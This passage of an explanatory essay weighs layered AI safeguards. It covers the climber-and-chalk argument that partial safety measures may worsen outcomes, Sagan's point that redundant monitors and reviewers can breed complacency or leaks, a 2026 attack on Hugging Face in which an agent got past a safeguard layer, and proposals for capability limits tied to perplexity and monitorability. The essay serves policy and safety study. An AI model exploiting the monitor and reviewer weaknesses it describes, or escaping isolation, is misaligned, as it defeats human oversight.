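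OpenAI's guidelines avoid part of this criticism because they apply before a training run continues and include investigating incidents. But they cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release, so a safety case that followed them would still describe only one part of the process.

Starting earlier would help AI developers less than it helps engine makers. An engineer can explain why a thicker blade survives a bird strike, but Pachocki describes frontier model training as a simple process that is hard to interpret and produces abilities that are hard to predict. Careful decisions during training therefore provide weaker evidence about the result. Those decisions can still prevent known mistakes, such as rewarding a model for breaking into other systems.

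### Can a partly effective stack make things worse?

A helpful but inadequate set of layers might encourage developers to build something more dangerous than they would otherwise dare to build. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, compare this to giving chalk to a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet above the ground when she asks for the chalk to improve her grip. It would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so she might die instead of breaking a few bones.

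Applied to AI, the argument has these premises:

- A serious safety failure will happen at some point.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
- Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
- People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and invite anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false. They don't apply the argument to sterile surgical instruments or locks on doors, because these don't help the danger grow.

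Optimists reject the first premise and argue that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Making failures rarer is not enough if the remaining failures do much more damage. Suppose AI without safeguards would certainly fail early and do 10 units of damage, while a failure delayed by safeguards would do 1,000. The safeguards would then reduce the expected damage only if they brought the chance of the later failure below 1 percent.

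Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can get that good. Safeguards depend on fallible people and devices, and each step toward perfection is harder than the last, while doing damage takes no precision. AI could help improve the safeguards, but if its abilities to protect and to harm people grow together, even a brief period in which the ability to harm is greater could lead to disaster.

A second reply is to make failure less damaging, like putting a mat under the climber. Isolation and resilience reduce both the damage from a failure and its likelihood, so the second premise is weaker for a set of layers that includes them than for one that only prevents failures. They would help little against a system powerful enough to defeat them too.

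Others argue that the benefits of AI might outweigh the damage from a first failure, or that people might learn from it and prevent later ones. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face gives some support to the idea of learning from failures, since it led OpenAI to isolate its models better and monitor them more widely. When one layer stops an agent that has got past another, developers can learn such lessons without the damage. The attack also weakens the comparison with the climber, because it didn't end development. If companies will keep building more powerful systems with or without good safeguards, removing the safeguards adds early failures without preventing later ones. The climber argument is stronger where safeguards determine whether a company goes ahead. In that case, it is a reason against using an unproven stack to justify building the next system, rather than against having the stack.

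In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan considered whether more guards would make nuclear facilities safer. He found that people can unintentionally undo the benefits of redundancy. Each new guard might help thieves from the inside. Guards may also become less careful because they expect others to notice a problem, and managers who feel safer may take more risks.

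All of this could happen with AI safeguards. A monitor with access to secret data is another system that might leak it, and a reviewer may approve an action quickly because a monitor has already passed it. Suppose a new layer halves the chance that each harmful attempt succeeds, but the company responds by giving the agent more access, which triples the number of attempts. The expected harm then rises by 50 percent.

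Redundancy can still work if Sagan's argument is right. Developers can give each reviewer a clear responsibility, restrict what monitors can access, and treat an added layer as a margin of safety instead of a reason to relax the others. They would have to keep doing this under commercial pressure, when they have the most reason to use up that margin.

### When developers cannot show that a stack is adequate

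OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 already bars the company from releasing a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. For "Critical" capabilities, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. OpenAI's leaders decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, with advice from an internal group and oversight by a board committee.

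In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, Help Net Security reported. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the restart to August 28. Smaller runs are a sensible way to gather evidence, but the full run may still produce abilities that the smaller ones did not.

Pachocki proposed on November 22 that all frontier developers agree on a limit they would not cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a broader proposal in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, which could rise as safety techniques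 and human abilities improve. Their proposal would also require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman want the limits even for perfectly aligned AI, because a system far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control.

They would base the thresholds on perplexity and other evaluations, and focus the criteria for passing the first threshold on monitorability. Those criteria would address a real weakness, but they would not show that a whole stack was adequate, because a model that is easy to monitor can still do harm if its isolation fails and nobody acts on the alerts.

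Perplexity also has problems as a threshold. Pachocki concedes that companies can't easily compare their figures, because they use different data, and that the measure misses improvements from chain-of-thought reasoning. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without appearing to approach the limit. According to Infocom, outsiders can't check OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code.

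Neither proposal settles who would enforce the rules. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Pachocki's version does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants governments to take on part of this role. Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* reports that, hours before Altman and Brockman published their proposal, he called for laws requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight of advanced AI.
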